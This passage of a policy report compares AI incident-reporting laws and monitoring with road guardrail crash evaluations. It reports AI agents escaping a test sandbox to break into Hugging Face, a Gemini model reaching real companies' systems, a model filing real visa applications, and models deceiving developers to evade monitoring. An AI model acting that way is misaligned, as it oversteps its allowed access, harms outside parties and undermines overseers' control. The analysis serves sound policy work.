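They then compared incidents by who had detected them. Of the 24 that an organisation's own monitoring detected, 87.5 per cent complied at least partly with the Act's monitoring provision, compared with 5.3 per cent of the 456 that journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts detected.

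The gap is much less informative than it looks, because Mumtaz and colleagues judged compliance partly by how an incident was detected. An incident caught by internal monitoring was therefore more likely to count as evidence of monitoring. The group of internally detected incidents is also small, and it probably leaves out many failures that companies found and fixed without telling anyone.

The 77.1 per cent figure has a different problem, which is that a news story about a harmful chatbot may not mention the developer's monitoring, just as a story about a guardrail death may not mention whether the state keeps an inventory. Mumtaz and colleagues relied largely on keyword searches, so they could have missed monitoring that a report described in other words. They also could not find monitoring that a company had kept private.

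Even a company's own documents can omit its monitoring. Sidhu and colleagues compared what 11 AI developers say about monitoring in their published safety frameworks and found no mention of user monitoring in Anthropic's, although the company's misuse report shows that it monitors users. The 77.1 per cent is therefore a better measure of how little the public can verify than of the share of developers that do no monitoring. The study also excluded malicious misuse, so it has little bearing on safeguards meant to prevent that.

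### Whether the developer should be the only collector

There is a fairly strong case for leaving collection to the developer, which has the best records and can fix what it finds. The developer also already holds the conversations, many of which are private. Sending them all to a government agency or a charity would create another place from which they could leak. Removing names may not be enough to protect people's privacy, because attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data, as Sidhu and colleagues point out.

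But the developer also decides what counts as a failure and which failures to publish. It may face lawsuits or lose customers if it is frank. The public learned about the wiki episode from people outside OpenAI, which shows why outsiders would want a second source even if the developer acts in good faith.

FHWA's pilot suggests one way to divide the work. Road agencies recorded the routine crashes, and federal investigators went to most of the serious ones. AI developers could likewise record all the failures they find in a common format and send an outside body the totals by model version and type of harm. The outside body would ask for conversations only when it investigated a serious case, which would expose far less private information than handing over the logs. To check whether the totals were complete, it would still need cases that the developer had not selected, from users' reports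 or its own covert tests.

### Models that leave the developer no logs

This division of work fails for downloadable models because the developer has no logs of conversations on other people's computers and may not know how many copies are in use. A terminal manufacturer is in much the same position after a sale, but a state can send someone to count the terminals.

A company that hosts a downloaded model for its customers may keep logs, and it could report failures as a developer would. Users can still complain, and outside testers can run the model themselves. These sources are little help in detecting misuse of a private copy, because the person misusing it controls any records and has no reason to share them.

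Even after a harm is discovered, investigators may not be able to tell which model was involved, much as the road agencies could not identify every terminal. Sidhu and colleagues examined the published frameworks of 11 developers, and only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's explicitly describe ways to trace a model's output after release. NVIDIA says it embeds watermarks that identify text or images as its models' output. A watermark could help identify the model in a known case, but it would not reveal hidden cases. Developers of downloadable models therefore have to rely more on testing before release, because they will learn much less afterwards.

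## What AI developers must report by law

AI developers can usually decide for themselves whether to report a failure they have recorded, because the law requires reports for only a small class of incidents. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required reports on general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California followed with SB 53 that September. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a revised version in March 2026, according to the legal summary *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois adopted a similar law in July 2026.

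Of the three state laws, only California's is in force in December 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and so does most of the Illinois law, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor.

### Who must report, and to whom

The state laws apply to developers of frontier models. The California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that has never trained a model above that threshold has no duty to report, even if its models are just as capable. The law encourages but does not require frontier developers to report incidents involving their smaller models.

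Frontier developers must report "critical safety incidents", which come in four kinds:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The risk must be of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.
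3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The same definition appears in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

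The EU AI Act places its duty on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones. Under Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, they must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, sets out what makes an incident serious. It must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

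- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, adds detail on how providers should track and manage such risks.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
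| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Who must report | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
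| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| What comes out | Yearly anonymised summary from 2027 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2028 | Yearly anonymised summary from 2029 | No routine sharing of lessons across the industry |
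| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* sets the Illinois deadlines and penalties. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The developer must then tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

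State reporting deadlines start at different points. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from the day it discovers an incident, which could be long after the incident happened, although the California Assembly's analysis of the bill describes the deadline as 15 days from the incident itself. A developer might also take weeks to decide that an event meets the law's definition of an incident. New York and Illinois leave less room for this delay, because their 72-hour deadlines start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred.

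The state penalties apply only to large frontier developers, which are those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but these provisions don't fine them for failing to do so. For a large company, the European penalty is by far the heaviest. Three per cent of a $10 billion turnover is $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for one violation.

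A state report can be very short. California's form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. All three states exempt the reports from their public-records laws, and the yearly summaries for the governor and legislature don't name companies. A highway department can look up a terminal's eligibility letter on FHWA's website, but a business choosing between two AI models could not learn from these summaries which one had failed.

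### Harm, near misses and weak safeguards

A reporting duty can begin at any of three thresholds. The highest is harm, as when a guardrail pierces a car and injures the driver. The next is a near miss, as when the rail enters the car but hits no one. The lowest is the discovery of a weak safeguard with no known harm, as when a repair crew finds that the head of a guardrail terminal jammed in a minor crash and the driver was unhurt. Road engineers would want to know about all three, because the jammed head may injure somebody in the next crash.

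The state laws mostly start at the first threshold, and they set it very high for misuse. A chatbot that helped someone plan a shooting would not trigger a report however many people died, because the laws list only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The European definition is broader and covers even a single death if the AI system led to it directly or indirectly. DLA Piper points out that the Act leaves many terms in this definition vague or undefined, so a provider could still dispute whether its system caused the harm or whether the harm was serious.

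An episode that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 fits the second threshold fairly well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications across May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the matter to the government. Nobody was hurt and nothing of great value was lost, so the harm-based parts of the state definition would not have applied.

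According to *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026), the European code of practice mentions near misses three times, while the Act never does. A company that signed the code must reassess its safety framework if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses can also be grounds for updating its report on a model, and they inform its search for new risks. However, the duty to file an incident report still depends on a serious incident.

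None of the four laws imposes a general duty to report at the third threshold. In GAO's covert test, for example, all four chatbots gave investigators information for an attack, which is strong evidence of weak safeguards. Neither the state definition nor the European one would cover the test, because it caused no harm and the chatbots did not deceive their developers.

The fourth kind of critical safety incident comes closest to covering safeguards that fail in use, because it requires no injury or damage. But it covers only a model that deceives its developer, not a filter that fails to stop a dangerous request or a user who talks a model out of refusing.

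Other provisions might reveal some weaknesses. Large developers must send California summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries might reveal a weak sandbox, but probably not a weak filter on a public chatbot. SB 53 also protects certain safety employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, even before it causes harm. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that the company itself has no duty to report such a danger, so the state depends on an employee being willing to come forward.

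### The break-in at Hugging Face

The hardest case so far became public on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents responsible were its own. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes what was known that month. OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity and confined the agents to a sandbox without internet access. The agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them in the test.

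It is debatable whether this was a failure in use. The classifiers did not fail, because OpenAI had switched them off on purpose, so the break-in is no evidence about how well they protect the public. But OpenAI was relying on the sandbox to contain the agents, and it failed, with a victim outside. Containing a model during a dangerous test is what a sandbox is for, so the sandbox failed in ordinary use. Similarly, if a crash-test car broke through the laboratory's fence and hit someone on a public road, engineers would learn nothing about the guardrail terminal, but they would want a better fence.

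The incident was not isolated. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic has reported similar incidents.

### Whether the state laws cover the break-in

The state definition does not exclude the break-in just because it happened inside a test, and California's reporting form must record whether an incident involved internal use. The agents' conduct matches two items on the list of catastrophic risks: they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But nobody was injured and the known damage was far below $1 billion, so the break-in does not fit any category that depends on harm.

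That leaves deception, which Arnold and Llerena break into three conditions:

- **The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer.** The agents bypassed restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen information, which could count. But they may simply have used every means available, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide it.
- **The behaviour must have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This condition is arguably met. OpenAI designed the evaluation to bring out hacking skills in a closed environment, and as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it had not planned for an attack on a real company.
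- **The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.** They consider this the hardest to satisfy, because a break-in with limited losses and no injuries is a long way from mass casualties.

They conclude that the law arguably did not require a report. They also object to the definition, because a developer often needs to investigate to find out whether a model was deceptive or whether the risk has grown. Reports are supposed to start that investigation, but under this definition the developer needs the results before it knows whether it has to report.

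California officials said that the break-in did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, called this gap in the law a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the break-in (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

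A similar break-in in 2027 would raise the same doubts in New York and Illinois, which share the definition. New York might be able to respond faster, because its law lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature.

### Whether the EU law covers it

In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an October article for Lawfare, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. At least two features of the Act could lead to this difference.

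One is that the definition depends on harm. Nobody died at Hugging Face, so the more likely grounds are serious harm to property or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, which might include rules on personal data. Whether an intrusion meets either test depends partly on what the agents reach. Agents that escape from the same sandbox could open a database of customer records one week and a folder of old test files the next. The safeguard would have failed in the same way both times, but only the first break-in might be reportable.

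The other is an exemption for research, testing and development of models not yet on the market, which does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reported that lawmakers and legal experts were unsure how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a supposedly closed test and affects real systems. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that a model may fall under the Act even if its developer never releases it publicly. If that is right, developers could not avoid the duty just by keeping a model in-house. It would still be better for the Act to settle the point explicitly, since developers do their most dangerous testing before release.

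OpenAI's dealings with the European authorities concern three separate incidents. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, as both GovAI and the Lawfare article state. The serious incident report that the European Commission confirmed on 7 September was about the German wiki where OpenAI's agents had been posting. For the third incident, known as RubyGems, a Commission spokesman said that OpenAI was in contact with the AI Office but had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

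The wiki report does not show that the law required OpenAI to file one. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, could not place the episode under any part of the Act's definition, and the Commission did not say when the report had arrived or which article OpenAI had filed it under. A company may report a doubtful case to be safe, and the code of practice makes that easier by stating that "reporting of a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing". For the same reason, OpenAI's report to the AI Office about Hugging Face is only weak evidence that it had to report.

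### Wide duties or narrow ones

The main argument for a wider reporting duty is that the current ones yield too little information. If a model contributed to 50 deaths, the government would learn of it even if no law required a report. Arnold and Llerena propose that developers report events that are unexpected, that show advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that reveal a failure of safety or security. That would cover the Hugging Face break-in and probably GAO's results. GovAI recommends including near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government testers, the attacked companies and the developers' own disclosures.

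Supporters of a narrow reporting duty can reply that AI safeguards fail too often for developers to report every case. Even at the better of Claude Fable 5.1's test scores, the one from Anthropic's own chat application, a million harmful requests would produce thousands of reports, most of them about minor lapses. A small state office could easily overlook an important one. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of SB 53 by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), lists how to sort incident information among the choices California has to make early.

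This is a good reason not to count individual bad answers, but less of a reason to ignore weak safeguards. A road engineer who learns that a terminal's head tends to jam need not file a report on every jam. An AI developer could file one report for each repeatable weakness, listing the versions affected, the kind of harm it could lead to and whether a fix is in place. A few dozen weaknesses might account for thousands of bad answers. The developer would still have to judge which answers share a cause, and it might group them too generously.

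Defensive behaviour is harder to deal with. A company that fears a penalty may send in everything, so nobody can accuse it of hiding something, or have lawyers write reports that reveal as little as possible. It may also stop looking for risks. Arnold and Llerena give the example of a duty that applies only to what a risk assessment finds, with no minimum standard for the assessment. A careless assessment is then the cheapest way to comply. They suggest setting such a standard and letting companies submit some information in anonymous, combined form. GovAI proposes trying out safe harbours, which would give a developer some legal protection in return for an early and candid report.

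Giving developers more time to report can also reduce the burden. Arnold and Llerena think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face break-in, can wait for a periodic report, so staff can deal with the problem first. Where speed matters, developers could send a brief notice first and the details later.

On balance the case for a wider duty looks stronger, provided that routine reports stay short. A state report is already little more than a date and a few sentences, so reporting near misses and repeatable weaknesses would take a large developer little work compared with investigating them. Full investigations could remain limited to serious cases. But this judgement is based on almost no experience. California's first yearly summary is not due before January 2027, and if the office cannot read the reports it already receives, a wider duty would only add more unread reports.

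The federal government may change the rules before the states learn much. After Anthropic's visa disclosure, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Days later, Hoefer writes, it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary incident practices. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard in place of its own if the two are at least substantially equivalent, even if the federal standard appears only in a guidance document. New York would still receive copies of the federal reports, and Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits.

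Even a much wider reporting duty would not give an engineer enough information to calculate a failure rate, because the state forms have no field for exposure, meaning how much a model is used. An official who received ten reports about one model and two about another could not tell whether the first was less safe or had more users.

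## How guardrail performance is measured on the road

To compare guardrail terminals, engineers need to know how often vehicles hit each kind and what usually happens when they do. They try to learn this from crashes on the road, through an in-service performance evaluation. The National Academies' *Performance Evaluation of Guardrail End Treatments* defines a device's performance as its distribution of crash severities, meaning the share of all its crashes that result in each level of harm, from property damage upwards.

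An evaluation of guardrails on the road can cover crashes that no laboratory test includes, such as a car sliding sideways into a terminal. But nobody controls the conditions of these crashes, and researchers usually have only a police report and the speed limit to work from, whereas a test engineer knows the speed, the angle and the state of the posts.

### The national method

States used to run these evaluations in different ways, which made their results hard to combine. In 2022 the Transportation Research Board (TRB), part of the National Academies, published uniform criteria in *In-Service Performance Evaluation* (NCHRP Research Report 1010). In *Multi-State In-Service Performance Evaluations of Roadside Safety Hardware*, Carrigan, Ray and colleagues (2022), the engineers who developed the method, expect it to become the standard for field studies, as MASH is for crash tests.

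The method has two tiers. A routine evaluation uses data the state already holds, generally including at least a crash database. If the results raise questions, the state can follow up with an investigative evaluation, which usually involves collecting new data in the field.

For terminals, a routine evaluation starts with the police reports of vehicles hitting a guardrail end. The state then has to work out which model each vehicle hit. Maine's staff read the reports by hand and tied each one to a maintenance database. Washington State's looked for a terminal within 250 feet of the crash, on the same route and in the same direction of travel. Once each crash has a terminal type, a spreadsheet calculates how often things went wrong. Seven of the method's measures apply to terminals:

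| Measure | What the evaluator looks for | Crashes included |
|---|---|---|
| C | The vehicle did not come to a controlled stop or pass the terminal in a controlled way | All |
| D | Something penetrated the occupant compartment | Single-vehicle |
| F | The vehicle rolled over | Single-vehicle |
| H | Someone was killed or seriously injured | Single-vehicle |
| J | The vehicle went on to hit a fixed object at the roadside | Single-vehicle, terminal hit first |
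| K | The vehicle went on to hit another vehicle, a pedestrian or another barrier | All, terminal hit first |
| L | Which part of the vehicle struck the terminal | Single-vehicle, terminal hit first |

The injury measures exclude multi-vehicle crashes because another car, rather than the terminal, may have caused the injuries. Measure L can show whether side impacts, which the crash tests omit, are more harmful than frontal ones.

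For each measure, the evaluator calculates the share of crashes with the bad outcome. The evaluator also calculates an effect size, which is the rate of death or serious injury in crashes with the bad outcome divided by the rate in crashes without it. If someone was killed or seriously injured in 5 of 20 crashes where the vehicle failed to stop, and in 10 of 100 where it stopped, the effect size is 0.25 ÷ 0.10, or 2.5.

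### Which crashes to exclude

An evaluator can include every crash or only those that resemble the laboratory tests. Washington calculated its results at four levels. The first includes every crash, the second excludes vehicles that terminals are not designed for, such as motorcycles, the third excludes roads with speed limits above 65 miles an hour, and the fourth applies both exclusions.

The narrower levels are fairer to the manufacturer, but a state that wants to know whether a terminal suits its interstates needs the first or second level. An evaluation at the third level would have excluded most of the fatal X-LITE crashes, which happened on 70-mile-an-hour interstates, along with the evidence behind Tennessee's complaint.

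The speed limit is also a poor guide to impact speed. Filtering crashes by speed limit excludes a driver who has braked to 40 mph on a 70 mph road but includes one travelling at 85 mph on a 60 mph road.

### When two terminals count as different

The share of bad outcomes in a sample is an estimate of a terminal's true rate, so the evaluator puts a 95 per cent confidence interval around it. If the study were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The national method treats two terminals as equivalent in performance if their intervals overlap.

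A study that finds no statistically significant difference between two guardrail terminals does not establish that they are equivalent. Smaller samples produce wider confidence intervals, so the fewer crashes a study includes, the more likely it is to miss a real difference.

Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is also stricter than a conventional significance test. Suppose two terminals have similar numbers of crashes, so that their rates have about the same standard error (the typical size of the chance error). In a conventional test at the 5 per cent level, the difference between the rates is significant once it reaches about 2.8 standard errors, but the intervals don't separate until it reaches about 3.9. A difference between those values would be significant in the conventional test and still count as equivalence here. The stricter rule does reduce false alarms when a state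 compares many pairs of terminals at once.

### Crashes that leave no record

All these figures are shares of recorded crashes. Police records miss many crashes after which the driver could leave, so they overstate the share that are severe.

If this inflated every terminal's figure equally, comparisons between terminals would still be sound. But a terminal that protects people well may let more of them drive away. Suppose vehicles hit two terminals 1,000 times each, with 10 severe crashes at each. At the first, 400 drivers leave without a report, and at the second, 700 do:

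| | First terminal | Second terminal |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Severe crashes | 10 | 10 |
| Drivers who leave without a report | 400 | 700 |
| Recorded crashes | 600 | 300 |
| Severe share of all crashes | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Severe share of recorded crashes | 1.7% | 3.3% |

The second terminal looks twice as dangerous, although it caused no more severe crashes and left more cars fit to drive.

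An earlier national manual, published in 2003, tried to account for unreported crashes. As the National Academies describe it, maintenance workers regularly inspect a sample of control sites and record any sign that a vehicle has hit the barrier. The state can then compare these marks with police reports for the same sites to estimate how many crashes go unreported. A 2004 procedure for Texas relied on repair crews to note whether each damaged terminal performed as intended, and to collect more detail only about devices that seemed to be performing badly. But crews miss any hit too light to need a repair.

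The 2003 manual also avoided the problem of unreported minor hits by measuring severe crashes per vehicle passing the device. This requires an inventory and traffic counts. Because a terminal on a sharp bend will be hit more often than the same model on a straight road, the manual adjusted for differences between sites.

### How many crashes a comparison needs

Even with complete records, severe crashes are so rare that chance can easily hide a real difference or create a false one. The 2003 manual told agencies to work out beforehand how many crashes they needed, and FHWA gave similar advice after its four-state pilot.

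The calculation needs two rates that the study should be able to tell apart, *p*₁ and *p*₂. By convention, researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when none exists, and want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which they call 80 per cent power. The number of crashes needed with each terminal is then approximately:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

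The 7.85 comes from the two conventions and is (1.96 + 0.84)². If one terminal severely injures or kills someone in 1 per cent of crashes and the other in 2 per cent, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 2,300 crashes with each. Larger differences and more common outcomes need far fewer:

| Rate with the safer terminal | Rate with the other | Crashes needed with each |
|---|---|---|
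| 1% | 2% | 2,300 |
| 1% | 3% | 770 |
| 1% | 5% | 280 |
| 15% | 30% | 120 |

The last row is closer to the rollover figures, which is one reason to measure rollovers as well as injuries. But even when a terminal has a low rollover rate, the rail can still enter the car.

Most studies have at most a few hundred crashes per terminal. If a terminal's true rate of severe crashes is 1 per cent, 200 crashes will produce two severe ones on average. Four or more will occur by chance about 14 per cent of the time, making the terminal look at least twice as dangerous as it is. If a state monitors nine such terminals, with 200 crashes each, there is about a 75 per cent chance that this will happen to at least one.

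A study can just as easily miss a real difference between terminals. A terminal with a true severe-crash rate of 2 per cent will have two or fewer severe crashes in 200 about 24 per cent of the time, and so may look no worse than one with half that rate. With 200 crashes for each terminal, a study would detect that doubling only about one time in eight. Finding no difference in such a study is therefore very weak evidence that the terminals are equally safe. To show that they are, researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter and collect data on enough crashes to rule it out.

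### The ET-Plus against its predecessor and its rival

In 2014, a University of Alabama at Birmingham study compared severe injuries and deaths across terminals accepted under Report 350. It reported worse results for the ET-Plus than for its predecessor, the ET-2000. FHWA commissioned a peer review of the study that December. Comparing the two models makes sense because their heads work in much the same way, but the ET-2000s still in use are older and may be on different roads.

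*Statistical In-Service Safety Performance Evaluation of Guardrail End Treatments* (Chitturi, Bremer and colleagues, 2017) compared the ET-Plus with the SKT, a rival extruding terminal, using crashes from 2005 to 2013. Engineers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison did the study, and the state paid for it.

They read 28,831 police reports by hand and found 2,844 crashes into guardrail ends. To identify the terminal, they used photographs that a state van takes every hundredth of a mile along the highways, choosing pictures from before each crash. Even so, they could identify it in only 1,300 cases. After they excluded some types of guardrail end, along with motorcycles, large trucks and buses, 955 crashes remained. Of these, 451 involved the two terminals they wanted to compare:

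| Worst outcome of the crash | ET-Plus | SKT |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 4 | 3 |
| Incapacitating injury | 3 | 36 |
| Non-incapacitating injury | 5 | 52 |
| Possible injury | 4 | 40 |
| Property damage only | 28 | 276 |
| **Total** | **44** | **407** |

Chitturi and colleagues used Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both terminals had the same pattern of outcomes. Across all five levels of severity, that probability was 2 per cent, so the difference was statistically significant. When they grouped the three worst levels together and the other two together, the probability rose to 45 per cent.

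The two results differ because the first depends mostly on the deaths. About 9 per cent of the ET-Plus crashes were fatal, compared with 0.7 per cent of the SKT crashes. Among non-fatal injuries, the ET-Plus looked no worse. Grouping the severity levels keeps a few deaths from dominating the result, but it also counts a death the same as a broken wrist, which is a serious drawback when the complaint about a terminal is about deaths.

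Chance alone is unlikely to explain why four of the seven fatal crashes involved the ET-Plus. If the fatal crashes had been spread at random over all 451 crashes, four or more would have involved the ET-Plus only about one time in 450. But this figure depends heavily on every terminal having been identified correctly. If one of those four had really been an SKT, it would be about one in 46. Wisconsin's photographs did not always show the difference between similar models, and in 40 other crashes the researchers could not tell an SKT from an ET-2000.

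The deaths also do not support any particular theory of what went wrong. Three of the 955 police reports described a guardrail end entering the passenger compartment, and none of the three involved an ET-Plus, though officers may have left this detail out of other reports. The study could not isolate the effect of the narrower guide channels because some of the 44 terminals may have been made before Trinity narrowed them.

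In the same tables, 2 of the 76 crashes involving the ET-2000 were fatal. That is a lower rate than the ET-Plus had, which fits the Alabama result, but the two models had only six fatal crashes in total, too few to confirm it.

Police judgements of injury add another uncertainty. Chitturi and colleagues found hospital data for 170 of the crashes. Police had recorded incapacitating injuries in 46 of these, but the medical scores supported that rating in only 14. Chitturi and colleagues called their comparison "suggestive only", which seems right. It is a good reason to examine the ET-Plus deaths in Wisconsin individually, but it can't reliably show how much more dangerous the terminal is.

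### Washington State's comparison

Washington was one of ten states that tried out the new national method. *Pilot In-Service Performance Evaluation of Guardrail Terminals in Washington State* (Abbott, Manchas and colleagues, 2022) covered crashes from 2016 to 2020. The state's transportation department paid for the study, and its own staff carried it out. The department had chosen and installed the terminals, so it might have preferred not to find fault with them. But under federal law, such safety studies cannot be used as evidence in lawsuits over crashes, so the state had less to fear from an unwelcome result.

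The summary reports "no measurable differences" between the major types of terminal, and the confidence intervals for the rates of death and serious injury all overlapped. The rate was 5.5 per cent with the SRT (slotted rail terminal; interval 3.3 to 9.1), about twice the 2.7 per cent with the SKT (interval 1.1 to 6.1). The state would have needed about 750 crashes with each terminal to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large, but it had roughly 250 with the SRT and 190 with the SKT.

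The ET-Plus, which the study grouped with its taller version, the ET-31, had a rate of 3.0 per cent, close to the SKT's. Its true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 1.0 to 8.4 per cent. That doesn't contradict the result from Wisconsin, because a terminal could be considerably worse than the SKT and still produce Washington's figures. The study found no severe crashes with the FLEAT, another extruding terminal, but it had only about 20 crashes to go on, so the true rate could reasonably be as high as nearly 15 per cent.

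For other outcomes, the summary is wrong even by the method's own rule. The main text reports that the old Breakaway Cable Terminal failed to bring vehicles to a controlled stop 46 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the ET-Plus. It also reports that the old terminal led to more collisions with roadside objects than the MSKT, a version of the SKT that meets MASH. Abbott and colleagues overlooked a third difference in the results. After hitting an SRT, 21 per cent of vehicles struck something else at the roadside, compared with 4 per cent after an MSKT, and the intervals for these two figures do not overlap at any of the four levels of exclusion.

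The SRT and the ET-Plus come close to being a fourth pair that differs. Vehicles failed to stop in 39 per cent of SRT crashes and 26 per cent of ET-Plus crashes. The intervals just overlap, so the method counts the two as equivalent, but an ordinary significance test on the same figures gives a p-value of about 0.02. With so many pairs to compare, one result like this could be chance, but it still shouldn't count as evidence that the terminals perform equally well.

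A change of denominator alters the ranking. The study's inventory gives the number of terminals installed and the crashes with each type, in counts that differ slightly from those in the statistical analysis:

| Terminal | Installed | Crashes | Severe crashes | Severe per 100 crashes | Severe per 1,000 terminals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway Cable Terminal | 9,511 | 108 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.3 |
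| SRT | 6,896 | 247 | 16 | 6.5 | 2.3 |
| ET-Plus and ET-31 | 2,564 | 93 | 3 | 3.2 | 1.2 |
| SKT | 1,610 | 185 | 5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| MSKT | 185 | 62 | 1 | 1.6 | 5.4 |

The SRT looks worst and the MSKT best when measured per crash, but the MSKT looks worst when measured per terminal, because of a single severe crash. The Breakaway Cable Terminal, a 1970s design, looks far safer per terminal than anything newer. This may have little to do with its design, since some of these old terminals stand at the trailing end of a guardrail, where traffic seldom hits them.

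There was one recorded crash for every three MSKTs but only one for every 88 Breakaway Cable Terminals, which suggests that some crashes were matched to the wrong terminals. The state may have put the new model where crashes are frequent. But vehicles may also have hit older terminals that repair crews then replaced with MSKTs. The inventory would then have listed the replacements, and the study would have wrongly attributed those crashes to the MSKT. Abbott and colleagues corrected for planned replacements under construction contracts, but they did not extract maintenance records. Wisconsin avoids this error by using earlier photographs.

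The more basic limitation is that the study had to leave out Measure D, because the state's database could not show whether a rail had entered a vehicle. People blamed the ET-Plus and the X-LITE for that failure. Measure C does not make up for the omission, because the study assumed a controlled stop whenever police recorded no further harmful event. A car that stopped because the rail had gone through it could therefore count as a success on Measure C, though a death or serious injury would still appear under Measure H.

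### The crash ratios in FHWA's X-LITE review

When FHWA re-examined the X-LITE in 2017, its best field data came from the early part of its four-state pilot. Alicandri wrote in her memorandum that the pilot had recorded just over 200 crashes with nine kinds of terminal. FHWA calculated the share of crashes that were fatal or caused serious injury and found that it did not support concluding that any of the nine was unsafe.

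That accurately describes the data, but the data could hardly have supported such a conclusion. Two hundred crashes among nine terminals average about 22 each. If 5 per cent of crashes into a terminal killed or seriously injured someone, about a third of samples that size would include no severe crashes. The memorandum gives no ratio for the X-LITE, so readers cannot judge how close it came to looking unusual.

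The pilot also left out most of the relevant states. Seven states had more than 80 per cent of the country's X-LITEs, but only one of them, Massachusetts, was in the pilot. The pilot covered only one of the three states that had reported deaths, Missouri. Alicandri acknowledged that the finding did not replace the states' own experience and asked them to send in their concerns.

People who wanted the X-LITE withdrawn could not have proved their case with a crash ratio either. Investigators had stronger physical evidence, such as panels that had failed to slide or a rail that had gone through a car. One well-documented crash of that kind can justify a closer look long before a statistical comparison is possible, but it cannot show how often the failure happens or whether a competing terminal would have done better.

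### Combining the states

No single state is likely to collect 2,300 crashes for each terminal model soon. At the rate it recorded crashes from 2016 to 2020, Washington would need about 45 years for the SRT, its most frequently hit model, and more than a century for the ET-Plus. Manufacturers change their designs much sooner than that.

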